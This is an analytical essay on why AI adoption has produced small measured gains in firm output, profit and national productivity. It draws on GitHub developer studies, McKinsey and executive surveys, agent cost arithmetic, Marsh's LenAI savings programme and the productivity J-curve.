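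The best evidence on bottlenecks in programming covers newer tools. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, up to agents that work on their own, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published 30% more releases (finished versions that people can install).

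Part of the drop from 17 times the code to 30% more releases probably reflects wordier code, since a line written by AI may do less than a line written by a person. But the gain also shrinks between commits and releases, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to the people who review changes and decide when a version is ready. If writing code became 17 times as fast and nothing else changed, the formula would give a 30% gain when writing had taken up about a quarter of the work, a plausible share for a large software project. The study was not a randomised trial, so developers who adopted AI may have been about to become more active anyway, in which case even the 30% overstates AI's effect.

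The formula can also be too optimistic, because it assumes people can move to wherever the work is. Suppose an insurer's claims handlers draft decisions on injury claims and a doctor has to approve each one. If the doctor is already fully booked, AI that doubles the handlers' speed lengthens the queue for approval without increasing the number of claims decided. To decide more claims, the insurer has to hire another doctor, let handlers approve simple claims themselves, or give the AI to the doctor.

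Many firms may not have looked for ways to reorganise production around AI. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) describes a field experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, some of which were told how other firms had done this. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the rest. An old insurer probably overlooks more uses than these young, technology-minded companies do.

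### From one user to the whole firm

A simple calculation combines these losses. Suppose that AI touches 40% of a user's work and cuts the time for that part by 30%, after allowing for checking and corrections. The user saves 12% of working time, or almost five hours in a 40-hour week, which would be an impressive survey result. If half of that time is lost to bottlenecks or low-value work and the other half becomes additional output, each user produces about 6% more. If a quarter of the staff use AI, and they contribute as much to output per person as everyone else, the firm's output rises by about 1.5%.

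The calculation multiplies the assumptions, so each matters as much as the others. If every employee used AI, the gain would be 6%. If all the saved time became output but only a quarter of staff used AI, it would be 3%. With both changes, the gain would be 12%, eight times the original, without a better model. The assumptions could also be too generous. If the time saving were the 3% that Danish workers reported rather than 12%, the firm's gain would be less than 0.4%.

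For a firm with $100 million in annual output, a 1.5% gain would add $1.5 million a year, which could easily exceed the cost of the software. But like the extra profit of the hypothetical insurer with 100 claims handlers, the gain could easily be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in the accounts.

### Whether agents remove the losses

The obvious objection is that this describes AI as a helper, whereas agents can now complete whole processes. An agent that reads a claim, checks the policy, asks the customer for a missing receipt and sends the payment leaves no steps for a person. The formula supports the objection, since the maximum speedup rises quickly as AI takes over more of a process. If AI does 40% of the process, it can become at most 1.67 times as fast, compared with five times at 80% and ten times at 90%. The Alibaba agent could handle less than 10% of chats and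 needed a human supervisor for each one, but that was in August 2024, and agents have improved so much since then that its performance is a poor guide to 2027.

Some recent evidence from AI companies supports the objection. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as they had from 2021 to 2024. Merged code has normally passed review, so this measures a later stage of the process than the amount of code written does. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

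Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced changes that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated those times, so the estimates may be far off, but such errors would not easily explain why the share is growing.

These companies are unusual, however, because they have the best models, staff who know how to use them, and work that a computer can partly test. Among the GitHub developers, agents raised the number of releases much less. Autocomplete tools had raised releases by about 10%, and agents that work alongside the developer by about 20%. Together these account for nearly all of the 30% increase, so agents that work on their own seem to have added many commits but few releases. They had been available for a shorter time,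 and a release can take months to prepare, so their effect on releases may not have appeared yet.

Agents also need supervision, and people can supervise only so many. Human Resources Director mentions research in which productivity suffered once employees managed more than three agents at once. If that limit holds, a firm can't multiply its output just by giving everyone 20 agents. It would also have to check the agents' work less, and whether it can do that safely depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A retailer can let an agent approve $20 refunds and accept that a few will be wrong. An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for surgery may end up in court, so it will probably keep a person in the process even if the agent makes fewer mistakes. Agents are therefore likely to remove the losses first where mistakes do little harm or software can catch them, and much later in medicine,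 law and large insurance claims.

Customer demand can also be a bottleneck, and an AI agent inside the firm can do little to raise it. Demirer and colleagues studied four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, including those of Apple and Google. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, sharply in some marketplaces and hardly at all in one. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps found almost no users.

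## Why higher output may not raise profit

A firm that gets more done with AI still has to pay for the AI, and competition may force it to pass much of the gain on to customers. Most companies report little or no effect on profit so far. They may still have gained, because a firm can be better off with AI than without it even while its profit falls.

### What companies tell McKinsey

Tinkoff and colleagues report that 37% of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey, the source of the 89% adoption figure, said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit. Most articles about the gap rely on this number. The share was 39% the year before, according to *The state of AI in 2025* (2025). With about 1,700 respondents, a two-point drop could easily be sampling noise, so McKinsey is right to call the share unchanged.

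Most of the effects are small. About 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and also described its value as significant. McKinsey calls their organisations "high performers", and their share hasn't changed either. The other 31% reported a smaller effect or didn't describe the value as significant. McKinsey's report doesn't include the wording of the profit question, so it is unclear whether respondents subtracted the cost of AI. Someone whose company saved $1 million with AI and spent $1.2 million on it could have answered that AI added to profit or that it didn't.

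The share of companies with some effect on profit can also stay flat while the effects grow. If AI added 1% to these companies' profit in 2025 and 3% in 2026, that share would still be about 37%. The share of high performers wouldn't reflect the growth either, because it includes only companies with effects of 5% or more.

Gains within single departments are at least as common. Among respondents whose organisation uses AI to manage its supply chain, 41% said it had cut costs there, though most of them put the cut at 10% or less. In marketing and sales, 37% reported higher revenue. Some people reported gains of this kind but no effect on the company's profit, and both can be true. If the supply-chain department accounts for 4% of a firm's costs and AI makes it 5% cheaper, total costs fall by 0.2%, which few executives would call an effect on profit.

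The figure of 80% who feel more productive comes from the same survey. Loran and others describe them as employees, but McKinsey put the question only to people who use AI in their own jobs, most of them executives or senior managers. Only 195 of the 1,490 were individual contributors, who manage nobody, so the 80% is a poor guide to how ordinary employees feel. The contrast with profit is more interesting, though, because many of these respondents are senior enough to see the accounts, and most had not noticed AI helping the company.

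### Why the same survey produced opposite headlines

Journalists drew different conclusions from these results. In a headline for the technology site IT Pro, Kelly reported that AI was "finally paying off" and quoted McKinsey on the gap. TechRadar's *Well it's about time* described AI as "on the road to ROI" (return on investment) "at last", repeating McKinsey's subtitle. An accountants' magazine was more restrained in *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (FM magazine, 2026). In *The companies getting the most from AI are rethinking how work gets done*, Estrada (2026) told finance chiefs that "only 37%" of companies had seen AI affect the bottom line.

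"Only" compares 37% with near-universal adoption, while "finally" compares it with an earlier time when AI supposedly paid nothing. The first comparison is reasonable as long as nobody expects every user of a technology to profit from it at once. The second has little support in the profit figures, which did not improve between the two surveys. The optimistic articles have better evidence elsewhere in the report. More organisations were scaling AI than a year before, and 60% of respondents expected theirs to invest more in the coming year, although plans to spend more are evidence of confidence rather than profit.

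McKinsey's data don't support Loran's conclusion that almost two-thirds of organisations have gained nothing financially from AI. The 63% who did not report a profit effect could include people who didn't know whether there was one and people whose company had gained too little to notice. A respondent from the insurer with 100 claims handlers would almost certainly be among them, since the insurer's profit rose by only 0.2%.

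### What executives say about productivity

Economists at universities and central banks have put similar questions to a more representative group of firms. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which ran from November 2025 to January 2026, 89% of executives said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity, defined as sales per employee, over the previous three years. Executives chose among five answers, from a large fall to a large rise. Counting small changes as 2.5% and large ones as 7.5%, the researchers estimated an average gain of 0.29% over the three years. If firms without AI gained nothing, the average gain for the 69% that use it was about 0.4%.

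The survey's five answer options measure effects this small only crudely. An executive who thought AI had added 0.3% had to choose between "no impact" and an answer that counted as 2.5%. If everyone who reported no impact had actually gained 0.3%, the true average would be about 0.56%, nearly twice the reported figure. That would still be far smaller than the time savings workers report.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and by 2.3% in the United States, although 60% of firms expected no effect. Yotzov and colleagues show that firms in these panels have forecast their own sales and employment well in the past, which makes the estimate more credible. Forecasts about AI have been less accurate. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. This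 year, 39% expect a reduction.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, measured the gain in two ways. They surveyed nearly 750 finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, in the same winter. One question asked directly how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025, and the average answer was 1.8%. Other questions asked how much AI had changed revenue and how much it had changed employment. From those answers the researchers calculated

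implied productivity gain = AI's effect on revenue − AI's effect on employment

with both effects in percent. If AI raises revenue by 1% and cuts employment by 0.5%, revenue per employee goes up by about 1.5%. The average implied gain was only 0.6%, so two-thirds of the improvement that executives perceived had not led to higher sales or a smaller workforce.

Baslandze and colleagues think the most likely reason is that revenue follows with a delay and doesn't yet reflect better quality. They point out that the implied gain executives expect for 2026, 1.8%, equals the gain they perceived in 2025. But the same executives made that forecast, and they may have overestimated their 2025 gain, as the developers in METR's first trial overestimated theirs. Delayed revenue and overestimation both fit the data, and the 2026 results will help to distinguish them, because any delayed revenue should have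 arrived by then.

The typical firm in the study spends little on AI. Median AI spending was about $2,000 in 2025, and executives expected it to be $35,000 in 2026, which is less than 0.1% of the median firm's annual revenue of $46 million. Such a firm could waste its whole AI budget without much harm. A few firms spend far more, and 30% of those with at least 500 employees expected to spend over $1 million in 2026. For the typical firm, then, the AI productivity gap can be a serious risk only if competitors get more from AI than it does.

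### The claim that 95% of projects earn nothing

In the summer of 2025, *The GenAI Divide* gave a much gloomier figure, claiming that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Many people have since repeated this as "95% of AI projects fail". Challapally, Pease and colleagues wrote the report at NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. They drew on interviews at 52 organisations, 153 survey responses from senior leaders at industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

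The 95% includes organisations that never tried an AI tool designed for a specific task. About 60% of organisations had looked into such a tool, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into use with a marked and lasting benefit. One in four of those that ran a pilot therefore succeeded, which is a respectable result for new business software. General-purpose chatbots did better still, with about 40% of organisations deploying them.

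The sample was also small and far from random, and the researchers relied on interviews rather than company accounts. An interviewee who could not name a benefit may have worked for a firm that had one. NANDA also had an interest in the result, because the report recommended agents that remember and learn, the kind of system its own work supports. The claim is a reasonable warning that many pilots fail, but it is close to useless as an estimate of how many AI projects lose money, and it predates most of the agents firms now use.

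### What AI costs

A firm usually pays for a chatbot by the user and for an agent by the amount of work it does. At $30 per user per month, a chatbot for 1,000 employees costs $360,000 a year whether or not anyone uses it. McKinsey's Michael Chui writes that companies increasingly treat this as a necessary cost, like office software. This makes budgeting easier, but a firm that counts the cost as general overhead may never compare it with what the chatbot saves.

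An agent's bill grows with its use, so each task has to earn back its cost. Suppose an agent prepares an insurance claim for $4 in token charges and saves 15 minutes of work, worth $10, for an employee who costs $40 an hour. A colleague then needs five minutes to check the result, which costs $3.33, so the insurer gains $2.67. If the agent typically needs two attempts, the token charge rises to $8 and the insurer loses $1.33 on the claim, although the employee would still truthfully report in a survey that the agent saved 15 minutes.

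The organisations that gain most from AI also seem to spend the most on it. McKinsey's high performers are more than twice as likely as others to spend over 15% of their technology budget on AI. Costs have limited coding agent use at 18% of them, compared with 6% of the rest. Cheaper models would probably increase use, and therefore output, faster at these firms than at a firm that has barely started.

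Subscriptions and tokens are only part of the expense. In a follow-up survey of 183 executives by Baslandze and colleagues, large firms expected to spend 55% of their 2026 AI budgets on subscriptions, services and training, 31% on building or adapting their own systems, and 13% on hardware. These budgets probably leave out much of the time managers spend choosing tools and employees spend learning them. If 1,000 employees each need two days to learn a new system, their firm gives up 2,000 working days, or about eight or nine years of one person's work.

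Accounting rules can also make the same spending affect reported profit differently. If a firm pays $5 million for an outside AI service, its operating profit falls by $5 million that year. If it spends the same amount building its own system, the rules may let it treat the system as an asset and spread the cost over, say, five years, so profit falls by only $1 million in the first year. Two firms with the same tool, spending and savings could therefore give McKinsey opposite answers.

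### Who keeps the saving

A firm's gain also depends on how much of the saving from AI it must pass on to customers. Take a firm with revenue of 100, a wage bill of 40 and operating profit of 10. Suppose AI saves it 1.5% of wages, or 0.6, which is the same percentage as the output gain in the earlier whole-firm calculation. If AI costs 0.4 and the firm passes none of the saving on, profit rises by 0.2, to 10.2.

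Now suppose that competition forces the firm to give half the saving to its customers through lower prices. It keeps 0.3, still pays 0.4 for AI, and its profit falls by 0.1, to 9.9. In general,

change in profit = (1 − *p*) × saving − cost of AI

where *p* is pass-through, one half in this case. The firm would break even if *p* were one-third. To join McKinsey's high performers, it would need AI to add roughly 0.5 to profit. Even if it kept the whole saving, that would require AI to cut wages by 2.25%, and with half passed on, by 4.5%.

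The calculation also assumes that the firm spends less on wages, which the Danish firms in Humlum and Vestergaard's study did not do. If the firm keeps all its staff and sells nothing extra, it saves nothing on wages and its profit falls by the full 0.4, however much time its staff save.

For much of what AI does, firms will probably have to pass a large share of the savings on to customers, because rivals can buy the same models. A firm that finds a cheaper way to process invoices can hold its prices while competitors still have the old costs. Once competitors' costs fall too, any firm can win customers by charging a little less, and the others have to follow. Firms with few competitors, or with data and methods that others can't easily copy, will keep more of the savings. Skilled staff can also take a share by asking for higher pay, and AI companies can do so by raising their prices.

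The firm whose profit fell to 9.9 may still have been right to buy AI. If its rivals use AI and cut their prices, it has to cut its own by the same amount to keep its customers, whether or not it has AI. Without AI, it would lose 0.3 in revenue and save nothing.

| Operating profit | Rivals don't use AI | Rivals use AI and prices fall |
|---|---|---|
| The firm uses AI | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| The firm doesn't use AI | 10.0 | 9.7 |

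AI is worth 0.2 to the firm in both columns. But a finance chief compares this year's profit with last year's, which was 10, so AI appears to have earned 0.2 in the first column and lost 0.1 in the second. A survey of profits would count the firm in the second column as evidence that AI doesn't raise profit, although the firm would be poorer without it.

If every firm in an industry adopts AI and prices fall, low profits from AI may persist even after everyone has learned to use it well. Redesigning jobs, as Mercer recommends, would then lower costs without necessarily restoring profit. A firm would still need to do it to avoid the bottom-right corner of the table, but its shareholders might never see the return they hoped for.

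The opposite error is also possible, because some firms profit from AI at a rival's expense. Baslandze and colleagues found that implied productivity gains were linked most closely to firms that wanted AI to improve their products or help them reach customers, and less to those that wanted to cut costs. Better products can enlarge a market, but some of the new sales must come from competitors. If an online shop uses AI to write better advertisements and takes $1 million in sales from another shop, its executives will report a gain, while the other shop's may not realise that AI contributed to their loss.

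### Why a firm can't read AI's effect from its accounts

Company accounts record what a firm earned and spent, but finding AI's effect requires knowing what it would have earned and spent without AI. If profit rises from 10 to 10.5 in the year a firm introduces AI, the cause could be AI, a price increase, a new product, or a competitor's bankruptcy. This is why Baslandze and colleagues asked executives to estimate AI's effect instead of inferring it from financial results. That was probably the best option available, but executives can't observe what would have happened without AI either, so their estimates are judgements that enthusiasm or disappointment can easily influence.

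A firm can measure AI's effect better by giving it to some offices and withholding it from others, but detecting a small effect requires a large trial. For example, an insurer with 100 branches might give AI to a random half of them. If costs at each branch typically vary by 5% a year for unrelated reasons and AI cuts costs by 1.5%, a standard statistical test would miss the effect about two times in three. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the insurer would need about 175 branches in each group. Measuring work more directly, such as by counting claims settled per hour, would require fewer branches but would not show how much of the gain reached profit.

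Some benefits are difficult to find in the accounts even when they are large. McKinsey's respondents mentioned innovation, customer satisfaction and employee satisfaction. If an insurer's AI catches more errors in claims, its accounts will show lower claims costs but nothing linking them to AI. If happier customers stay an extra year, the revenue arrives later and looks like any other revenue. About a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build the function itself with coding agents. That could save a lot of money, but the avoided purchase doesn't appear in the accounts.

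Studying only the firms that report success doesn't help much either. High performers are about twice as likely as other organisations to have a defined process for measuring what AI does for them. Nearly three-quarters of them have fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the rest. McKinsey takes this as evidence that such practices lead to profit, and it may be right. But an organisation that has no way to measure AI's effect would find it hard to attribute 5% of its profit to AI, as McKinsey's definition of a high performer requires, so the definition tends to select firms that measure. Profitable firms can also afford more redesign. The sample included only 92 high performers, too few to separate these explanations.

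### Marsh's own savings

Marsh is a good test of whether higher output raises profit, because it uses AI on a large scale, is cutting costs, and publishes quarterly accounts. Its main assistant, LenAI, runs on a private version of OpenAI's models. Puneet Satyawadi, chief operating officer of Marsh International, said in August that LenAI was available to every colleague in more than 80 countries. *Inside Marsh's AI build* (Green, 2026) reports that staff once sent it 3,000 to 5,000 prompts a month, and by August were sending a million a week. Employees had also built about 2,000 reusable tools inside LenAI for colleagues with similar jobs. Marsh had given a newer platform, LenWork, to 27,000 people within weeks.

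A million prompts a week, spread over the group's 95,000 employees, is only about ten per person, or two per working day. The count also measures use rather than benefit, since a prompt can save an hour or waste five minutes. Satyawadi calls the usage data "tremendous information" for deciding where to make larger investments. Marsh will be able to see from it where AI is popular, but not whether it is valuable there, because people may use it most for tasks that are easy to hand over and matter little, such as tidying emails.

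The savings come from a programme called Thrive, which Marsh announced in October 2025. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the programme would include "automation efforts and workforce actions" and generate about $400 million in savings over three years, at a cost of about $500 million. The $400 million is probably the yearly saving Marsh expects by the end of the three years, since a three-year total of that size would not cover the programme's cost. In October 2026 Marsh raised the target to $600 million, or about 2% of its annual revenue.

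It is hard to say how much of Thrive's savings will come from AI, because Thrive combines several kinds of change. Marsh McLennan (2025) announced a new unit, Business and Client Services, to centralise investment in operations, data and AI. Merging three claims-processing teams into one, for example, saves money even without AI. Giving the merged team an AI tool saves more, but the tool may work only because the merger put all the data in one place, so no calculation can neatly divide that saving between the merger and the tool.

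The number of prompts gives a very rough estimate of AI's share of the savings. If each prompt saves a minute, a million a week save about 16,700 hours, the working time of about 420 people. At an assumed cost of $100,000 per employee, that is worth $42 million a year, or about $210 million if each prompt saves five minutes. AI's share of the $600 million yearly target would then be between 7% and 35%. The estimate could be too low, because it leaves out automated systems that work without prompts and any growth in use since August. It could also be far too high, because it assumes that Marsh turns every saved minute into a smaller wage bill. On balance, LenAI probably accounted for a minority of the savings in August 2026.

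Marsh appears to be turning some saved time into lower wage costs. Sellers (2026) reported in *Marsh looking to cut even more costs* that the company had begun to "harvest some attrition", which presumably means leaving posts empty when people quit. Middle- and back-office roles are shrinking, and the savings are meant to fund new producers, the staff who win business and look after clients. Part of the saving will not appear as profit for some time, if ever. When a broker replaces a clerk with a producer on the same salary, its wage bill stays the same, and the benefit depends on whether the producer brings in clients.

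Producers are expensive to find and keep. Sellers (2026) reports in *Poaching wars* that Marsh spent $30 million in one quarter fighting rivals over staff. At that rate it would spend $120 million a year, a fifth of the Thrive target. Whether the money goes to lawyers or to the staff themselves, competition for staff can use up savings just as competition for customers can.

Many things besides AI affect Marsh's profit, as its results for the third quarter of 2026 show. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Marsh Q3 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $6.86 billion and a 6% rise in adjusted operating income, which leaves out certain unusual costs, to $1.5 billion, an increase of roughly $85 million. In the same quarter, consulting revenue rose by 14%, reinsurance revenue fell by 6%, and Marsh took $144 million in charges for litigation over Greensill, a finance company that collapsed. It was also paying to absorb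 McGriff, a broker it had bought. If AI were saving $100 million a year, it would add $25 million a quarter, which an outsider could not detect in these figures. Marsh's managers have more detailed information, but Marsh made LenAI available to everyone, so they cannot compare its users with employees who lack access. Marsh introduced LenWork gradually, which made its effect easier to measure, provided that Marsh recorded how people worked before they received it.

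Marsh also has reasons to credit AI generously. Investors tend to prefer a company that modernises to one that merely cuts jobs, and Oliver Wyman sells advice on AI to other firms. Some of the AI tools that Marsh describes to investors are products for clients. On the conference call that introduced Thrive, management also presented Sentrisk, which assesses supply-chain risks, and Aida, an assistant for human-resources departments, according to an AlphaStreet transcript. Any income from these products counts as revenue and does not show whether AI has made Marsh's own staff more productive.

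The investment bank William Blair estimates that brokers' operating margins could rise by five to eight percentage points over the next five to ten years, partly because AI can reduce middle- and back-office costs. For a broker with Marsh's revenue of $27 billion, that would add $1.4 billion to $2.2 billion a year, several times the Thrive target. The reduction in office costs seems plausible, since brokers process a great many documents. But Marsh's large clients employ professional buyers who know roughly what a broker's work costs. If Aon, Gallagher and Marsh all automate the same paperwork, those buyers will ask for lower fees, and any of the three could win an account by agreeing.

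## Why gains can arrive late, and what national statistics show

Most firms have earned little profit from AI. AI may be worth little to them, or its gains may take years to arrive. Economists debated the same question about computers. In 1987 the American economist Robert Solow remarked that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Firms had been buying computers for about two decades, yet productivity growth had slowed. Growth picked up in the mid-1990s, and many economists concluded that the gains from computers had been delayed.

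### The example of electric motors

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft that drove the machines through belts, so the machines had to stand near the shaft. Many of the first owners to electrify only replaced the engine with a large electric motor, which saved some fuel. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electricity did little for American manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

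In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson treat this as one case of a general pattern. They also cite early industrial Britain, where wages stagnated for about half a century while industry accumulated capital and new inventions.

An insurer that gives its claims handlers a chatbot and changes nothing else is like the factory that attached a new motor to its old shaft. But the comparison may exaggerate how long AI's gains will take to arrive. Factory owners often needed a new building, whereas an insurer can run AI on the computers it already has. The comparison also relies on a technology known to have succeeded. Few people write histories of technologies that failed, though those also began with years of poor results.

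### How the productivity J-curve works

Electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. AI is probably another. To use such a technology well, a firm has to train staff, organise its data and design new processes. Like buying a machine, this work costs money now and brings benefits later. Statisticians count the machine as an investment but treat most of the other spending as running costs, so the labour spent on this work appears to have produced nothing.

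Suppose an insurer with 100 claims handlers takes ten of them off claims for a year to prepare data and redesign the work. It settles 10% fewer claims with the same staff, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. The next year all 100 return to claims, and the new process lets them settle 3% more than they originally did. Measured productivity is now 14% above its low point, although the process has improved by only 3%. The insurer needs a little over three years at the higher rate to make up for the claims it didn't settle.

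This dip and later rise is the productivity J-curve. To show how it distorts national statistics, Brynjolfsson and colleagues start from growth accounting, the standard way of splitting growth in output into its sources:

*g(Y)* = (*rK*/*Y*) × *g(K)* + (*wN*/*Y*) × *g(N)* + *g(A)*

*Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *N* is labour, and *g* is the yearly growth rate of the quantity in brackets. *r* is the yearly cost of using a unit of capital and *w* is the wage, so *rK*/*Y* is capital's share of income and *wN*/*Y* is labour's. The last term, *g(A)*, is growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth that the other terms don't explain. If output grows by 3%, capital grows by 3% with a share of 40%, and labour grows by 1% with a share of 60%, then capital accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the growth in output, labour for 0.6, and total factor productivity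 for the remaining 1.2.

Uncounted investment enters this equation in two places. While firms are building up skills and new processes, *Y* is too low, because it leaves out what they are building. Once they use them, *K* is too low, because it leaves out what they have built. Both errors end up in *g(A)*, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that

true *g(A)* − measured *g(A)* = (*λ*/*z* − 1) × (*zI*/*Y*) × (*g(I)* − *g(K)*)

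Here *I* is investment in the new technology, *z* is its purchase price, and *λ* is its full value once it works, including the associated training and reorganisation. If each $1 of software needs $2 of training and reorganisation, *λ*/*z* is 3 and the first bracket is 2, the amount statisticians miss. *zI*/*Y* is the counted investment as a share of output, and *K* is now the stock of this kind of capital only.

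Suppose firms spend 1% of output on AI, this spending grows by 50% a year, and the stock of AI capital grows by 30%. Then true productivity growth exceeds measured growth by 2 × 1% × 20%, or 0.4 percentage points a year. Some years later, AI spending might be 3% of output and growing by only 5%, while the stock still grows by 15%. The error is then 2 × 3% × −10%, or −0.6 points, so official figures overstate productivity growth. If spending and the stock grow at the same rate, there is no error, however much hidden investment there is.

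Firms' hidden investment is hard to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. If investors value a company at far more than its counted assets, the excess may reflect skills and processes that the accounts omit. Adjusting for hidden assets linked to computers and software raises their estimate of American total factor productivity to 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004, according to a later abstract of the paper, and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The official figures therefore missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year between the two dates.

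These figures are less encouraging for AI than they may seem. If the curve had turned upward, the difference between true and official productivity would have begun to shrink, but it was still growing in 2017, decades after firms began buying software. The method also counts excess market value as useful hidden capital, even when it comes from investors overvaluing technology companies or from a company having no competitors.

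In 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that unmeasured investment in AI would have to total $107 billion a year to explain the slowdown in American growth after the financial crisis. Companies' measured investment in AI was $26 billion to $39 billion in 2016, so each measured dollar would have had to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of unmeasured spending. They considered this plausible for 2017 because earlier research had found up to $12 of market value for every $1 spent on computers. But AI spending had been much smaller a few years earlier, so unmeasured AI investment could not explain most of the slowdown.

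### The dip in American factories

The best evidence that firms go through such a dip comes from manufacturing. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data on about 28,500 factories in 2021 and about 55,000 manufacturing firms between 2012 and 2017. AI here mostly meant tools such as cameras that spot faulty products and software that predicts when a machine will break down. About 23% of factories used any AI in 2021.

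McElheran and colleagues scored each factory on how much it used AI. Factories one standard deviation above the average score had 1.33% lower total factor productivity than otherwise similar factories. When the researchers compared the same firms in 2012 and 2017, those that had adopted more AI had lost about 2%.

A third method, based on managers' answers about whether a lack of expertise had held back AI at their factory, gave an estimated loss of 44%. That estimate applies only to factories that adopted AI because they happened to have the expertise. These were about 3% of the sample, and they tended to be less digitised than the average factory and further from their firm's headquarters. The margin of error spans losses of roughly 13% to 65%. McElheran and colleagues warn against treating the 44% figure as typical.

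Hidden investment alone can't explain these losses. Factories that adopted AI accumulated more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, and older factories lost the most. About half of the older factories' loss came from dropping management routines that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with front-line workers. Better statistics would not remove that part of the loss, but managers could avoid it. Training is still worth investing in, even when the statistics don't count it as investment.

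The evidence for the later rise is weaker. Between 2017 and 2021, firms one standard deviation higher in AI use had 0.8% more employment growth and 0.5% more sales growth than others, but only 0.3% more growth in labour productivity. That makes up less than a fifth of the earlier loss of about 2%, though the two figures measure productivity somewhat differently. The youngest firms gained closer to 2%. These results also include only firms that survived until 2021, so they probably overstate the benefits of AI.

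All of this AI predates chatbots, which are much easier to install than a camera system on a production line, so an office that adopts one may have almost no dip. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported a small average productivity gain. But an office that avoids the dip because it changes nothing else may also miss the later gains.

In September 2026 the chief technology officer of McGill, an insurance broker like Marsh, said that returning to processes already run with AI had brought larger efficiency gains than first introducing it, as O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *McGill says AI's 'best' productivity gains come second time around*. This is what the delay argument predicts, since McGill could redesign the work once it knew what AI could do. However, the models had probably also improved between the two attempts, so some of the extra gain may have come from better software.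 The comparison is also one executive's judgement of the firm's own projects.

### What the national figures show

American labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output grew at a rate of 3.7%, while hours worked barely increased. The 2.1% rise over the whole year, reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, is a better guide because a single quarter can be misleading.

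Since late 2019, American productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. An hour of work now produces almost 5% more than it would have at the old rate, but these figures don't show how much of that gain, if any, came from AI.

Something other than AI must have caused most of the acceleration in U.S. productivity, at least at first. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration to the start of 2023 and puts growth from then until the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7% a year. ChatGPT had launched only weeks before the acceleration began, and in September 2023 just 3.7% of American firms used AI. Suppose these firms employed 7% of workers, since larger firms adopt more, and AI made each of those workers 5% more productive, which is far more than most executives report. National productivity would have risen by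 0.35%, less than a third of one year's extra growth.

AI could be contributing more now that it is more widely used. Executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues put the gain at about 0.1 points a year, while Baslandze and colleagues used revenue and employment to calculate a gain of 0.6 points in 2025. AI could therefore account for between a seventh and nearly all of the extra growth. But productivity growth has not clearly accelerated as AI spread. The share of American firms using AI rose by about 40% in the year to October 2026, and productivity grew by 2.1% in roughly that period. The first estimate of growth a year earlier was 1.9%, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics has since raised its figures for 2025.

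Those revisions are large enough to hide AI's effect. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of hours worked in each quarter from mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged. Together with growth in the fourth quarter, this raised average annual productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. The increase is twice the yearly gain that executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues attribute to AI.

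The same data show that labour's share of American output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Rising wages are therefore unlikely to explain why so few firms see higher profits from AI. If AI is producing large gains, more of them may be going to customers, or to the companies that sell AI and the chips it runs on.

Economists who credit AI with faster growth mostly don't attribute that growth to firms using AI better. Vanguard's *AI, oil, and a changing global economy* (2026), by Jumana Saleheen and Thiago Ferreira, forecasts that the American economy will grow 3% in 2027 and calls this a structural transformation. But it attributes growth so far to investment, and expects broad productivity gains to "take a few years". Jérôme Haegeli, Swiss Re's chief economist, also calls AI a powerful engine of growth, but says the real test is whether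 investment leads to wider productivity gains.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the economist Robert Gordon's 2015 work as a rival explanation for slow growth, in which recent technologies matter less than people hope. Gordon made that argument long before current AI models existed, so it is weak evidence about what they can do. Still, productivity would also grow slowly if a technology were overrated.

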